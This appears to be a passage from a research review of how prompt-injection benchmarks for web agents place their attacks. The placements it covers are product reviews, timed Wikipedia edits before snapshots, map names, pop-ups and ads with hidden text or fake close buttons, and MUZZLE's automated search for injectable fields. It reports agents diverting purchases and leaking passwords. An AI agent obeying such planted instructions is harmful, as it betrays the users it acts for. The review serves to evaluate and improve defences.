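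In the delivery-address tests, BrowserUse with GPT-5 changed the address in 2.8% of runs with one template and 88.9% with the other. Both templates put the injection in a review, so placement cannot explain the difference.

Users may also have trouble noticing a successful attack. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of all runs but disrupted the requested task in fewer than a fifth. For example, an agent can buy the right product but send it to the wrong address.

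#### Starting on the homepage or at the injection

One experiment measured how the agent's starting point, which VWA-Adv had fixed in advance, affects an attack's success. The researchers tested BrowserUse with an attack that steers purchases, starting the agent at the shop's homepage, the search results, the product page or the injected review itself. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent had to do the whole task and 97.2% when it started at the injected review.

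Judging by the agents' logs, the difference seems to have come from runs that went wrong before the agent reached the review. If agents that reached it followed the injection equally often from either starting point, about 73% of the full runs got that far (70.8 / 97.2 ≈ 0.73). The researchers therefore expect the danger to grow as agents get better at navigating long tasks. That assumes better agents would be no more resistant to the injection once they read it.

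VWA-Adv's rates are more comparable to the 97.2% figure, because its agents also start where the attack is. The gap in StakeBench is not a valid correction for VWA-Adv's rates, because the two benchmarks use different agents, models and attacks.

Even when the agent starts on the homepage, the test leaves out much of the attacker's difficulty, because the researchers have already planted a review on the page of the product named in the user's request. A real attacker who reviews one of 90,000 products has to wait for a customer who wants it, or write many reviews and get each one approved.

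#### A misleading product image

A small separate experiment tested product images. The researchers asked BrowserUse with GPT-5 to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, and repeated the task 30 times under each condition. They added false bestseller badges and other promotional cues to the picture of the 15-pack, the least popular choice, without changing the page's text. The agent chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the pack also had a low rating, the agent still chose it in 23.33% of runs.

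The altered picture gave the agent false information instead of an instruction, and it could have misled a human shopper too. In the clone, only staff could have uploaded it. A marketplace seller could try to upload it on Amazon, but Amazon's rules for a product's main image forbid added text and badges. A study of this attack on Amazon would need to assume that the site's checks missed the image, or test a picture that follows the rules.

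## Wikis and maps: public editing and frozen copies

Strangers can rewrite the text of a Wikipedia article, whereas in a product review or forum reply they can only add their own. An injection on Wikipedia can therefore sit in the middle of text that an agent treats as reference material. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia has no edit function, so only the researcher can plant anything in the running clone.

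An injection in a Wikipedia article could do damage on other sites. In one of Zhou and colleagues' example tasks, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on the map and writes the route into the README of a GitLab repository. An injection in the museum article would reach an agent already logged in to GitLab as a maintainer.

### An archive that visitors cannot edit

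Kiwix packages a whole website into one compressed archive, called a ZIM file. A small program, kiwix-serve, delivers the archive's pages to a browser. Its documentation lists every kind of request the program accepts. Visitors can open a page, search, get suggestions, jump to a random article and browse the catalogue of archives. No request on the list lets them edit a page, add one or leave a comment.

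Anyone who holds the ZIM file can add, rewrite or remove pages in the existing archive with pyzim, a programming library for ZIM files. A researcher who plants text this way should also check the search function, because Kiwix searches an index stored in the archive. If the index is out of date, an agent that searches for the new words may not find the article.

The encyclopedia in ServiceNow's revision also appears to be read-only, despite its "MediaWiki" label. ServiceNow lists a program of only 115 MB and a separate download of about 100 GB, and its start-up command attaches the download as read-only. MediaWiki has to write to a database whenever someone saves an edit, so this arrangement fits a Kiwix archive much better. Opening the clone and looking for an "Edit" tab would settle the question.

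Kiwix also has an optional setting that shows visitors a warning page before they follow a link to an outside website. If an injection directs the agent to the attacker's site, this setting adds an obstacle that live Wikipedia doesn't have.

### Who can write on the live Wikipedia

An injection in the clone can still be realistic if an outsider could have made the same edit on the live site, as with the unlocked article in the earlier comparison of clones and imitated sites. The rules below apply to the English Wikipedia.

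| Field | Who can write it on the live site | In a Kiwix copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an existing article | Anyone, unless the page is protected | Yes |
| New article | Accounts at least four days old with ten edits | Yes, if it exists when Kiwix makes the archive |
| Article's talk page | Almost anyone | Normally not |
| Edit summary in the page history | Anyone who can edit the page | No |
| Another person's user page | Established accounts | Rarely |
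| Site menus and notices | Administrators with special permissions | No, Kiwix has its own toolbar |

The fields missing from the copy include talk pages and edit summaries, which are both easy for an attacker to use. People rarely protect talk pages, and an edit summary usually stays in the page history after someone undoes the edit. An agent that checks an article's recent changes could read an injection in an edit summary days later.

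BrowserGym, a toolkit for running web agents, gives the Wikipedia user page of "The other Kiwix guy" as the encyclopedia's address. An injection on that page could reach every agent that starts there, but a newcomer to Wikipedia could not have edited it.

Ying and colleagues also use a Wikipedia clone, but their attacker has far more control over its pages than an ordinary editor.

### What an edit has to survive

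**Page protection** restricts who can edit an article. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and only administrators can edit fully protected articles. Most articles have no protection. Administrators mainly protect pages that attract vandalism or disputes, so a study that plants injections in articles about famous politicians should check whether each one is protected.

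**Edit filters** check each edit against rules when the editor tries to save it. A filter can reject the edit, warn the editor or tag the edit for review. Wikipedia also keeps a list of banned links and makes newcomers solve a CAPTCHA when they add outside links. Some filters are private, so a clone can reproduce only part of this system.

Volunteer patrollers watch recent changes, and automated programs undo obvious vandalism, often within seconds. Many editors also follow particular articles. They usually review an edit by comparing the page's source before and after the change, so they can still see a sentence that an attacker has used styling to hide from readers.

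*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) has the best figures on how long bad edits last. It covers edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identifies reversions by the phrases editors typically use when undoing a change, and measures the time since the previous edit. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day. Roughly 32% took more than an hour, which helped raise the average to 2.5 hours.

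These times cover only edits that somebody undid, so they exclude edits that nobody noticed or that a filter rejected. The method can also underestimate how long reversions took, because it assumes that the bad edit was always the most recent one. An injection that openly addresses AI agents would probably be removed quickly, but a false opening time or a changed web address could last much longer, particularly in an article that few people follow.

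### Edits timed before a snapshot

An outsider can get text into a frozen copy only by having it on the live page when someone makes the copy. Editors may remove the text from the live page minutes later, but it stays in the copy.

Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They studied the official copies of Wikipedia, known as dumps, which many AI developers use as training data. Copying started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day for the English edition. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. If a program reached an article nine hours into one dump, it would probably reach it about nine hours into the next. These predictions were mostly accurate to within about 30 minutes, with roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty about when the earlier copying had happened.

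An attacker has to edit an article before the dump copies it, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo the change first. Carlini and colleagues calculated the chance that the dump would capture a malicious edit to each article, averaged the results, and chose the timing that gave the highest average. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a dump.

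The estimate is conservative about timing. It counts an edit as too late if the program might already have passed the article, and it gives editors until the latest possible copying time to undo the change. It also assumes only one attempt per article. But it leaves out limits on how fast an account can edit and bans on the attacker's internet address, which would make altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia very hard. Those restrictions matter less to someone who wants to change a single article. Carlini and colleagues calculated the figure from past records and made no edits themselves.

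They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to attack than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

#### Kiwix's own crawl

Kiwix collects the pages for WebArena's encyclopedia itself, so the 6.5% figure doesn't apply directly. Kiwix says that collecting and packaging the full English Wikipedia takes about 6 to 10 days, and it aims to do this every month. It publishes its progress, so an attacker could tell when a crawl was under way but might not know when it would reach a particular article.

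If the crawl could reach the article at any point in those 6 to 10 days, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have roughly a 1.0% to 1.7% chance of being captured. Repeating the edit would improve the odds, but would also attract attention and could get the page protected.

Kiwix's *FAQ* says that users cannot update an archive piece by piece, so an attacker's edit that made it into one would remain until they downloaded a whole new file. Some archives might not include the edit, though, because they contain only part of each article. The "mini" version of Wikipedia, for example, keeps only the introduction and summary box.

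An attacker can no longer plant an injection in WebArena's existing archive through a public edit. Zhou and colleagues date the archive's content to May 2023, while the address in BrowserGym's instructions contains "2022-05". On either date, an attacker would have had to write the injection before WebArena existed, so any injection in a test on that archive is almost certainly the researcher's own work.

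A timed edit is a more realistic threat to a newly made archive that people use. Kiwix lists several projects that use its server to provide websites offline, including Internet in a Box and Kolibri. A clone could reasonably represent one of these offline libraries. The study would then need to assume, and should state, that the attacker's edit was live during the crawl.

### What a fair wiki test would need

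A better clone would run MediaWiki with editing turned on. A few hundred Wikipedia articles would be enough for many tasks, provided they included the pages an agent might open along the way. The researcher should import each article's revision history and copy its protection level from the live site on a stated date.

The researcher could then plant the injection through the edit page, using an ordinary account that meets any requirements for account age and number of edits. This would leave a normal entry in the page history. If Wikipedia's public filters can run on the clone, the edit should have to pass them too.

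No patrollers would visit the clone, so the study also has to state how long it assumes the edit would last. Suppose an injection succeeds against 20% of agents that open the article while the edit is live. If agents open the article at a steady rate throughout the day, and the attacker makes one edit that day, the daily success rate depends heavily on the survival time:

| Assumed survival time | Share of the day the edit is live | Success rate among all agents that open the article that day |
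|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 2.5 hours | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 20% |

The 20% is invented for the example. The shortest and longest survival times are the points by which about half and 90% of the reversions in the study by Carlini and colleagues had happened, and the middle one is the average time to reversion. A study could report all three rates, because the only way to find out how long a particular injection would last is to plant it on the live site, which would put real users at risk.

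A test on the Kiwix copy can still be useful if the study reports its result as the success rate while the edit is live.

### Names and notes on the map

OpenStreetMap is a public map that volunteers edit, much as they edit Wikipedia. Anyone can register for free and change the name of a café, add a description or draw a new road. Changes go live without prior approval, but the site limits how much new accounts can edit, and volunteers can undo vandalism and block the people responsible. Users can also leave notes about errors, and the site has accepted these from people without accounts.

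Names and descriptions on the map can have at most 255 characters. That is enough for an instruction of a sentence or two, although a name that long would look odd. Notes can be longer, but they appear only when a user turns on the notes layer or opens a note directly.

It is less clear whether WebArena's map clone accepts edits than whether its encyclopedia does. According to ServiceNow's *Map*, the clone runs the OpenStreetMap website with its own database, so it may have kept the original's accounts and editing pages. The start-up command marks the encyclopedia's data as read-only, but not the map's. However, a local copy of the OpenStreetMap website needs extra configuration before its built-in editor works, and ServiceNow's page doesn't mention whether anyone has done this. A researcher can check whether editing works by registering an account and trying to rename a café.

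Even if the clone accepts the new name, an agent may not see it. The clone stores the website's data, the map pictures, the search data and the routes separately:

| Where the agent looks | What supplies the text | Would a saved edit appear there? |
|---|---|---|
| The place's own page | The website's database | Yes, if editing works |
| The map picture | A separate database, with images drawn in advance | Only after the researcher updates the data and redraws the images |
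| Search results | A separate search database | Only after an update |
| Directions | Files prepared for driving, cycling and walking | Only after the researcher rebuilds them |

On the live site, an accepted edit spreads to the map image and search results without further work by the attacker. A researcher can therefore update the clone's separate databases by hand and still simulate an outside attacker, as long as an ordinary account could have added the new name. Names on the map are part of the image, so an agent that works from screenshots could read them, but one that reads only the accessibility tree would miss them.

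Copies of OpenStreetMap, like archives of Wikipedia, can preserve vandalism after the original site has removed it. In August 2018, Snapchat and other apps that used Mapbox's maps showed an antisemitic name for New York City. Volunteers had already removed the name from OpenStreetMap, but Mapbox's copy still contained it.

The user's task limits which of these fields the agent is likely to read. In one of WebArena's sample tasks, the agent compares walking and driving times between a cinema and a museum in Pittsburgh. It would use the search box and the directions, so it could come across a planted place name, but it would have no reason to open a note.

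## Pop-ups, banners and rewritten pages

Some studies put the injection in a pop-up window, a banner or the page's own layout. Unlike replies, reviews and wiki articles, these have no form in the clone that a visitor could fill in. The studies report some of the highest success rates for attacks on browser agents, so it matters whether anyone but the experimenter could have changed the page in the same way.

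### How a test changes the page

One method is to edit the clone itself. The site's software builds its pages from templates, so a banner added to a shared template appears on every page that uses that template until the next reset.

Other researchers add code around the browser instead of changing the server. Test software such as BrowserGym already carries out each of the agent's actions and collects the resulting page. A wrapper around that software can run a script that adds a pop-up after the page loads and before the agent observes it.

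An attack can also change only the agent's copy of the page. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks through online advertising, points out that an earlier pop-up attack worked this way. The pop-up was never part of the page, so an agent that read the accessibility tree could not have come across it.

All of these methods bypass the site's permissions, so the placement is experimenter-only unless the study can identify someone else who could have made the same change.

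### DoomArena step by step

Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, present a framework for adding attacks to existing agent tests. To set up an attack, a researcher chooses or writes four parts:

1. **Attackable component.** This is the part of the test that the attacker controls, such as a web page, a product catalogue or the user.
2. **Attack.** This supplies the malicious content. The simplest version returns fixed text at every step, and a more advanced one has a language model write new text based on what the agent has done so far.
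3. **Gateway.** This is the wrapper that delivers the attack. It replaces the functions that start a run and carry out each action, so it can insert the content before the agent sees the next page.
4. **Success filter.** This checks whether the attacker has succeeded, for example by comparing the browser's current address with the attacker's.

The parts are interchangeable, so a researcher can move an attack from one site to another or give the attacker a different role. Boisvert and colleagues want researchers to limit attacks to plausible parts of the system, but the software cannot check whether they do. In one of their examples, a few lines of code add malicious product reviews by changing the page at each step. Customers can write reviews, but reviews added this way bypass a shop's approval process.

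The main web tests use WebArena's forum and shop, and assume the attacker has bought advertising space. The banner is an image with an injection in its text description, which screen readers use and most people never see. The pop-up contains a harmless visible notice and a hidden injection, formatted to look like lines from the accessibility tree that the agent reads. The agents received no screenshots, so how the advertisements looked had no effect.

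The table gives attack success rates without a defence, for 114 forum tasks and 192 shop tasks.

| Site | Model | Banner | Pop-up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Forum | GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Forum | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.5% | 88.5% | 96.4% |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 35.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Shop | GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 71.3% | 86.5% |
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40.6% | 42.7% | 97.4% |

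Single attacks worked less often in the shop than on the other site, though pop-ups worked almost as often against GPT-4o. Claude resisted more than half of the shop's pop-ups but almost none of the attacks that combined a pop-up with a banner. Both sites used the same kind of advertisement, so the sites or their tasks must also have affected the results.

An attack counted as successful if the agent went to the attacker's address. The banner also told the agent to include sensitive information from the page in that address, but checking only the destination cannot show whether the agent did so. These rates are therefore closer to intermediate than end-to-end success.

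### What a pop-up does besides carrying text

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the forum attacks on later models. Banners succeeded in 32.4% of tasks against GPT-4.1 and 10.5% against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but pop-ups still succeeded in 90.4% and 81.6%. Both kinds of attack succeeded every time against Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model.

A warning in the prompt reduced both of Claude's rates to zero. GPT-4.1's pop-up rate fell only to 73.4%, and its banner rate hardly changed. Even with no successful attacks, Claude completed only 20.2% of its tasks with pop-ups, compared with 58.8% without them.

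Part of the reason is that a pop-up covers the page. Kerboua and colleagues built a filter that keeps only the lines of the accessibility tree relevant to the user's task. With the filter and the warning, GPT-4.1 followed 1.0% of the pop-ups but completed only 2.0% of its tasks. The filter hid the injection from the agent, but the pop-up still blocked the buttons underneath. Showing the agent the close button would not have helped, because that button also contained the injection.

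Blocking the rest of the page in this way requires control over its layout, which someone posting a forum comment doesn't have. A study that counts unfinished tasks as damage from prompt injection is therefore partly measuring the effect of the obstruction.

The wrapper can also put an advertisement where a real site might well have none, such as on a forum's error page. A few banner attacks got past the filter when the agent opened a missing page or a single image, where the injection made up most of the content.

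### SecureWebArena's rewritten pages

SecureWebArena (Ying et al.) applies six types of attack to six cloned sites: WebArena's forum, shop, shop back office, GitLab and Wikipedia, and VisualWebArena's classified ads. The attacker controls each page's structure and styling.

In 210 of the benchmark's 330 tasks, the attack is in the user's own request, either as an added instruction or as a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The other 120 tasks are divided equally among four kinds of attack that appear on the page.

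The payload delivery rate (PDR) is the share of tasks in which the attacker's ultimate goal was achieved. For each task *i*, *dᵢ* is 1 if the final state shows that the attacker achieved this goal and 0 if not. For *N* tasks, the rate is

PDR = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

The value for each task comes from logs of each site's state, such as changes to its database. The table shows the range across nine agents.

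| Attack on the page | What the attacker adds | PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A window over the page | 76.67% to 100% |
| Advertisement | An advertisement that looks like part of the site's interface | 3.33% to 93.33% |
| Distraction | Confusing visual elements, such as conflicting signals | 23.30% to 50.00% |
| Injected text | Instructions in the interface, such as a fake tooltip | 0% to 46.67% |

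Each agent faced 30 tasks of each kind, five per site, so one task changes a rate by 3.33 percentage points. The paper's text gives advertisement rates of 80.00% for UI-TARS-1.5 and 76.67% for Aguvis, two models trained to operate graphical interfaces, but its table lists those figures as pop-up rates and gives both models an advertisement rate of 3.33%.

A tooltip is part of the site's interface, so adding a fake one requires control of the page, as adding a pop-up does. SecureWebArena also has no separate category for text that ordinary users posted. The gap between pop-ups and injected text therefore does not represent the difference between an attack by a site's owner and one by a commenter.

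Ying and colleagues also ran a small test on the live Amazon and Wikipedia sites and concluded that the threats in their benchmark carry over to real websites. They could not control the content of those sites, so they tested only attacks in the user's request. The results therefore provide no evidence that anyone could put SecureWebArena's pop-ups on Amazon, or that agents there would follow them.

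### Prismata's narrower attacker

Villa and Tan give the attacker less power. Prismata, the defence whose labels separate a site's own content from everyone else's, assumes a harmless site on which the attacker controls only user posts, sellers' listings or external content such as advertisements. The attacker cannot run scripts on the site itself, and any script in an advertisement must stay inside a sandboxed frame, which the browser isolates from the rest of the page.

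Villa and Tan open with the example of the malicious review of a bow, but their main tests use three kinds of pop-up: an offer of a shortcut, a notice that the agent's task is finished, and an order to ignore its instructions. The test software lets each attack module run JavaScript in the browser to add the pop-up. Villa and Tan describe the pop-ups as imitations of advertisements from outside networks and consider their positions realistic. The tests therefore fit the stated attacker only if an advertiser could have put the same pop-up in the same place.

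An agent using GPT-5.4-mini interacted with the shortcut in 63.9% of runs, the false completion notice in 92.5% and the instruction to ignore its task in 100%. With Prismata, the rates were 2.1%, 0% and 0%. A click on the pop-up was enough to count as a successful attack.

The team also ran a small test with WASP's user-posted injections. Without Prismata, one attack succeeded in 42 runs, and with it none did. These attacks differ from the pop-ups in wording and goal as well as placement, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of access. With only one success to prevent, the test also provides very little evidence of how well Prismata handles injections in user posts.

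Advertisements are also a relatively easy case for this defence. Few tasks require the agent to read them, so Prismata can remove them from the agent's view. But if Alice asks for the best-reviewed bow, Prismata has to leave the reviews readable, including Eve's.

### The objection to owner-level access

Evtimov and colleagues object that an attacker who controls a trusted site can rob its customers without an agent. *Who Pays the Price* argues that tests that let an attacker freely rewrite a page measure "a threat surface that no real reviewer or seller commands", so readers cannot treat the success rates as an estimate of risk in actual use.

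The argument is sound for reviewers and sellers, but other attackers are possible. An advertiser can put content on a page without owning the site, and some site owners are malicious. Researchers can also defend owner-level access as a deliberate worst case. These defences fit some tests better than others.

### What an advertiser could buy

Wang and colleagues make the most careful case that attackers could realistically plant injections in advertising. They criticise earlier studies for letting the attacker edit a page's HTML, know the user's request or access the model's internal parameters. Their attacker has none of these advantages and can supply only text, images and links. The attacker tries to get the agent to click through to a page that the attacker owns and can fill with any content.

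In a test on 72 VisualWebArena tasks, agents encountered advertisements based on example formats from Google AdSense, a service that places advertising on other people's websites. The attack advertisement claimed to be blocking content that the agent needed, and its link was disguised as a close button. Given the accessibility tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o clicked on it in 93.51% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 66.67%. Neither model clicked on an ordinary coffee advertisement, or on one that only told it to abandon its task.

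In tests with numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot, GPT-4o clicked on pop-up advertisements in 93.99% of tasks and on banner advertisements in 77.32%. The rate for a sidebar version was 81.01%, but that figure includes pop-ups on sites without a sidebar. Changing the size had a larger effect than changing the format. Shrinking the pop-up from about 8% of the screen to 4% reduced its rate to 37.96%.

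The attacker did not need to know the user's request either. Wang and colleagues had a model guess likely requests from a site's homepage and rewrite the advertisement to suit them. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 reading only the accessibility tree, this raised the click rate from 37.92% to 63.89%. Advertisers can look at a site's homepage, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker can too.

#### Whether the page has room for it

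The weak point is how the advertisement reached the page. Wang and colleagues wrote a mock advertising server that controls the browser remotely and makes it run a script whenever a page loads. The script builds the advertisement and adds it to the page. The content stays within the limits for advertisers, but the test does not show that the site would have had an ad space of that size and position, or that an advertising network would have accepted the text.

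Boisvert and colleagues also add the advertising space themselves, as do Villa and Tan. A researcher can check a clone's pages and settings for a built-in slot, but the real site may have one even if the clone doesn't. As with the read-only encyclopedia, the researcher can add what the clone lacks if the result matches the real site.

By that test, bought advertising is plausible on only some of the imitated sites:

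- **Reddit and Amazon** both sell advertising, but much of it looks like the content around it. A typical Reddit advertisement is a promoted post with a headline, an image and a link, and Amazon sells sponsored product listings.
- **Wikipedia** carries no paid advertising.
- **A shop's back office or a company's own GitLab server** would have no reason to show advertisements from strangers.

SecureWebArena includes pop-up and advertisement tasks on all six of its clones, but the advertising argument does not apply to those on Wikipedia, GitLab or the back office. On the forum, a promoted post that the clone labels as advertising would be more realistic than a pop-up over the thread.

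#### Whether a network would show it

Wang and colleagues' limits also exclude some of the other studies' attacks. They say an attacker who works through advertising networks can no longer place content anywhere on the page or hide it from people. DoomArena's pop-up contains custom HTML with invisible text, so it breaks these limits even though its attacker is supposed to have bought the space. The hidden description in its banner is harder to judge, since an advertisement's image can have alternative text. A study would need to show that a particular network lets buyers write that text and passes it on to the page.

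Visible text has to get past the advertising network's checks. Google's advertising rules prohibit advertisements that imitate system warnings or show close buttons that do not work, and the AdInject advertisement depends on a false close button. Wang and colleagues argue that networks have a financial interest in being fairly lenient, and malicious advertisements sometimes get through. But the AdInject experiment assumes the advertisement has already been approved, much as StakeBench assumes for its reviews.

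A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), relies on the same argument. It assumes that the attacker can show a pop-up through an advertising slot or an injected overlay. The pop-ups are drawn on screenshots of ten websites, including Amazon and the BBC, so there is no working slot and no advertising network that could reject them. The attack generator can also change background settings on the page that contains the pop-up, which an advertiser normally could not do.

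### Malicious and compromised sites

An attacker who runs the site or has broken into it has owner-level access and doesn't need an advertising network. Liu and colleagues treat these cases as equivalent for simplicity, but the cases differ in why the agent is on the site and what the attacker stands to gain.

Rewriting the whole page is realistic when the clone represents an unfamiliar shop that turns out to be fraudulent, because a user might send an agent there or the agent might find it through a search. It is less realistic when the clone represents an established forum where the user has an account and a long posting history, because a stranger's new site would have neither.

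An attacker who breaks into a site gains its visitors and their trust. But the attacker can also read what the site stores and redirect every visitor's browser to another address, and neither requires an agent.

Several of the tests measure outcomes that an attacker who owns the site could get anyway. DoomArena counts a visit to the attacker's address, and AdInject and Prismata count clicks. DoomArena's banner also asks for sensitive information, but that information is on the page the agent is viewing, where the site's owner could often read it directly. A high success rate in these tests therefore shows that the agent is easy to misdirect, but not that this attacker has gained anything new.

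A site's owner gains more from an attack when the agent can also access something outside the site, such as the user's email inbox in the attack on Comet. A test of owner-level access would therefore be more informative if it put the valuable data on a second site and counted success only when the agent delivered that data to the owner. The Zoo's connected sites would suit this test.

### Worst cases as stress tests

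Researchers can also deliberately give the attacker more power than is realistic. If an agent resists an attacker who controls the whole page, it seems reasonable to expect it to resist one who can only write a comment.

The results do not fully support that expectation. In SecureWebArena, UI-TARS-1.5 had a PDR of 3.33% for advertisements and 20.20% for injected text, even though the advertisements were designed to be more visually deceptive. Wording can also matter more than placement. GPT-4o ignored every AdInject advertisement with instructions to abandon its task but clicked on nearly all of those presented as an obstruction. A researcher who had tested only the first wording would have concluded that the agent was safe from advertisements of that size and position.

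Strong attacks are more useful for comparing defences, because a defence can show an effect only if some attacks succeed without it. Attacks on undefended agents often succeeded in Prismata's pop-up tests but almost never in the WASP test. Pop-ups can also expose a defence's side effects, as when the filtered agent ignored the injection but could not reach the page underneath.

They can also make a poor defence look good. In DoomArena, GPT-4o checked for attacks and stopped the run when it found one. This defence reduced the attack success rate to zero on the forum and the shop, but the agent completed none of its tasks there. An attacker who could get an advertisement onto every page could use this defence to stop the agent from working.

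### Who plants instructions on the public web

Scans of real websites can show which kinds of people already plant instructions for AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers then reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

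They then sorted the injections by who had introduced them:

| Who introduced the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A third party whose content the site hosts, such as an employer posting a job | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The operators' share of injections is large partly because one change to a template or server setting can affect thousands of pages. Ordinary users wrote only 1.8% of the injections, but those injections appeared on 28% of the affected sites.

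The operators also had different aims from the attackers in the benchmarks. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Many were instructions for AI systems to produce nonsense, leave personal or copyrighted material alone, or reveal that they were bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. The most common targets were programs that collect data from websites, so many operators seem to have been protecting their own content.

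More than half of the operators' injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. These injections would never reach a browser agent, because browsers don't display headers or include them in the accessibility tree. The scan is good evidence that site owners plant instructions, but it offers little support for tests in which an owner covers a forum with pop-ups to hijack visitors' agents.

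In April 2026, Google published a similar conclusion from its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI systems away and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most seemed to come from individual website authors who were experimenting or joking.

Both scans probably undercount some of the placements that matter most to browser agents. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a search for stock phrases will miss a review that misleads an agent in ordinary language. The archive also saves pages without running their scripts, so it misses advertisements that those scripts would load. The scans therefore cannot show how often advertisers plant injections.

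Google recorded a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not say how many pages had them. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study. However, website owners can copy a popular phrase from one another, so reuse does not necessarily mean that they share a tool.

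## How the choice of field changes measured attack success

Moving an injection from one field to another can change its success rate because the agent may be more likely to read one field than the other, or more likely to obey what it reads there. To measure these effects, a study has to change only the field. Most of the benchmarks above don't attempt this. Four studies from 2026 vary the placement, but three of them usually change the wording too.

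### How MUZZLE finds a field

MUZZLE, the automated attack system built by Syros and colleagues, picks its fields from the agent's own route through a site. It works in five steps:

1. The agent does its user's task with no attack present, while MUZZLE records the pages it sees and all traffic to and from its model.
2. A language model lists the fields the agent encountered and scores each from 0 to 1. The score reflects how visible the field is to the agent, what access an attacker would need and how much text would fit.
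3. The agent carries out the attacker's goal as if it were an ordinary task, which shows MUZZLE the steps involved.
4. A second browser agent, logged in as a malicious user, writes a short placeholder in the top-ranked field. MUZZLE tries different injections at the point where the placeholder enters the first agent's input, until one changes the model's next step, and then writes that injection into the field through the backend.
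5. The first agent does its task again. If it never saw the injection, MUZZLE moves to the next field. If it saw the injection and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text.

The model in step 2 estimates the required access from a record of the agent's run, without consulting the site's permission rules. Step 4 is a better check because it uses an ordinary account.

That check can still go wrong. In one published example, the malicious agent is instructed to type the placeholder into an issue's comment box and stop without submitting it, so nobody else would see the draft. But in the example input to the victim's model, the placeholder is in the thread above the comment box, where a submitted comment would be.

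### Why replies worked best

Syros and colleagues tested three attacker goals on each of three sites from The Zoo, with five runs per goal. The agent used GPT-4o.

| Site | Fields MUZZLE found | Most effective field | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | Issue title, description and comment | Comment | 11 of 15 runs | 3 of 15 |
| Postmill forum | Post title, post text and reply | Reply | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
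| Classified ads | Listing title, description and reply | Reply | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

On Gitea, a comment on an existing issue is easy to add and draws less attention than a new issue. In the successful runs, MUZZLE used the first issue visible in the repository.

On the forum, new posts mostly failed because they were too far down the feed for the agent to see. No real members post in the clone, so its many imported posts and its sort order probably kept the new ones out of view. On a busy live forum, other people's new posts would also push them down. The user's task also made the agent more likely to see replies. In one published example, the agent had to comment on a particular post, so it was certain to open that thread.

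The result for classified ads is harder to apply to real sites, because Craigslist doesn't have the reply field that worked best in the clone.

Syros and colleagues do not give a success rate for each field. MUZZLE also did not try every field equally often, because it starts with the one it ranks highest.

The attacker's goal also made a large difference. On the forum, the agent gave away the user's password in four of five runs but deleted the user's account in only one. On Gitea, the agent never finished adding a webhook, which requires filling in a long form.

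The paper's headline total of 44 attacks is the number of successful runs across all its tests, so some goals are counted more than once. The other tests used GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL-32B, a second type of agent, and attacks that crossed from one site to another. All three models date from 2024 or 2025.

### MUZZLE against WASP's template

Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's injections with the fixed template from WASP, running each ten times per site. MUZZLE's injections achieved the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's template.

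| Injection | Gitea | Forum | Classified ads | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP's template | 10% | 0% | 50% | 20.0% |
| MUZZLE's | 90% | 90% | 80% | 86.7% |

Syros and colleagues attribute part of MUZZLE's advantage to better fields, such as issue comments instead of issue descriptions. But the wording also differed, because MUZZLE had refined its text against the victim's own model, while WASP's template stayed the same. Syros and colleagues do not say which field held the template in this test.

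The choice of goals also helped MUZZLE, because the comparison used only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. In the original search, MUZZLE completed the attacker's goal in 15 of 45 single-site runs. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a known attack works when repeated.

In a smaller test, Syros and colleagues varied the field and the wording separately. The attack's goal was to add an unauthorised collaborator on Gitea. They chose the page element at random, always used the issue title, or let MUZZLE choose. With each method, they tried a plain instruction, WASP's template and MUZZLE's refined text. They ran each combination five times with no retries.

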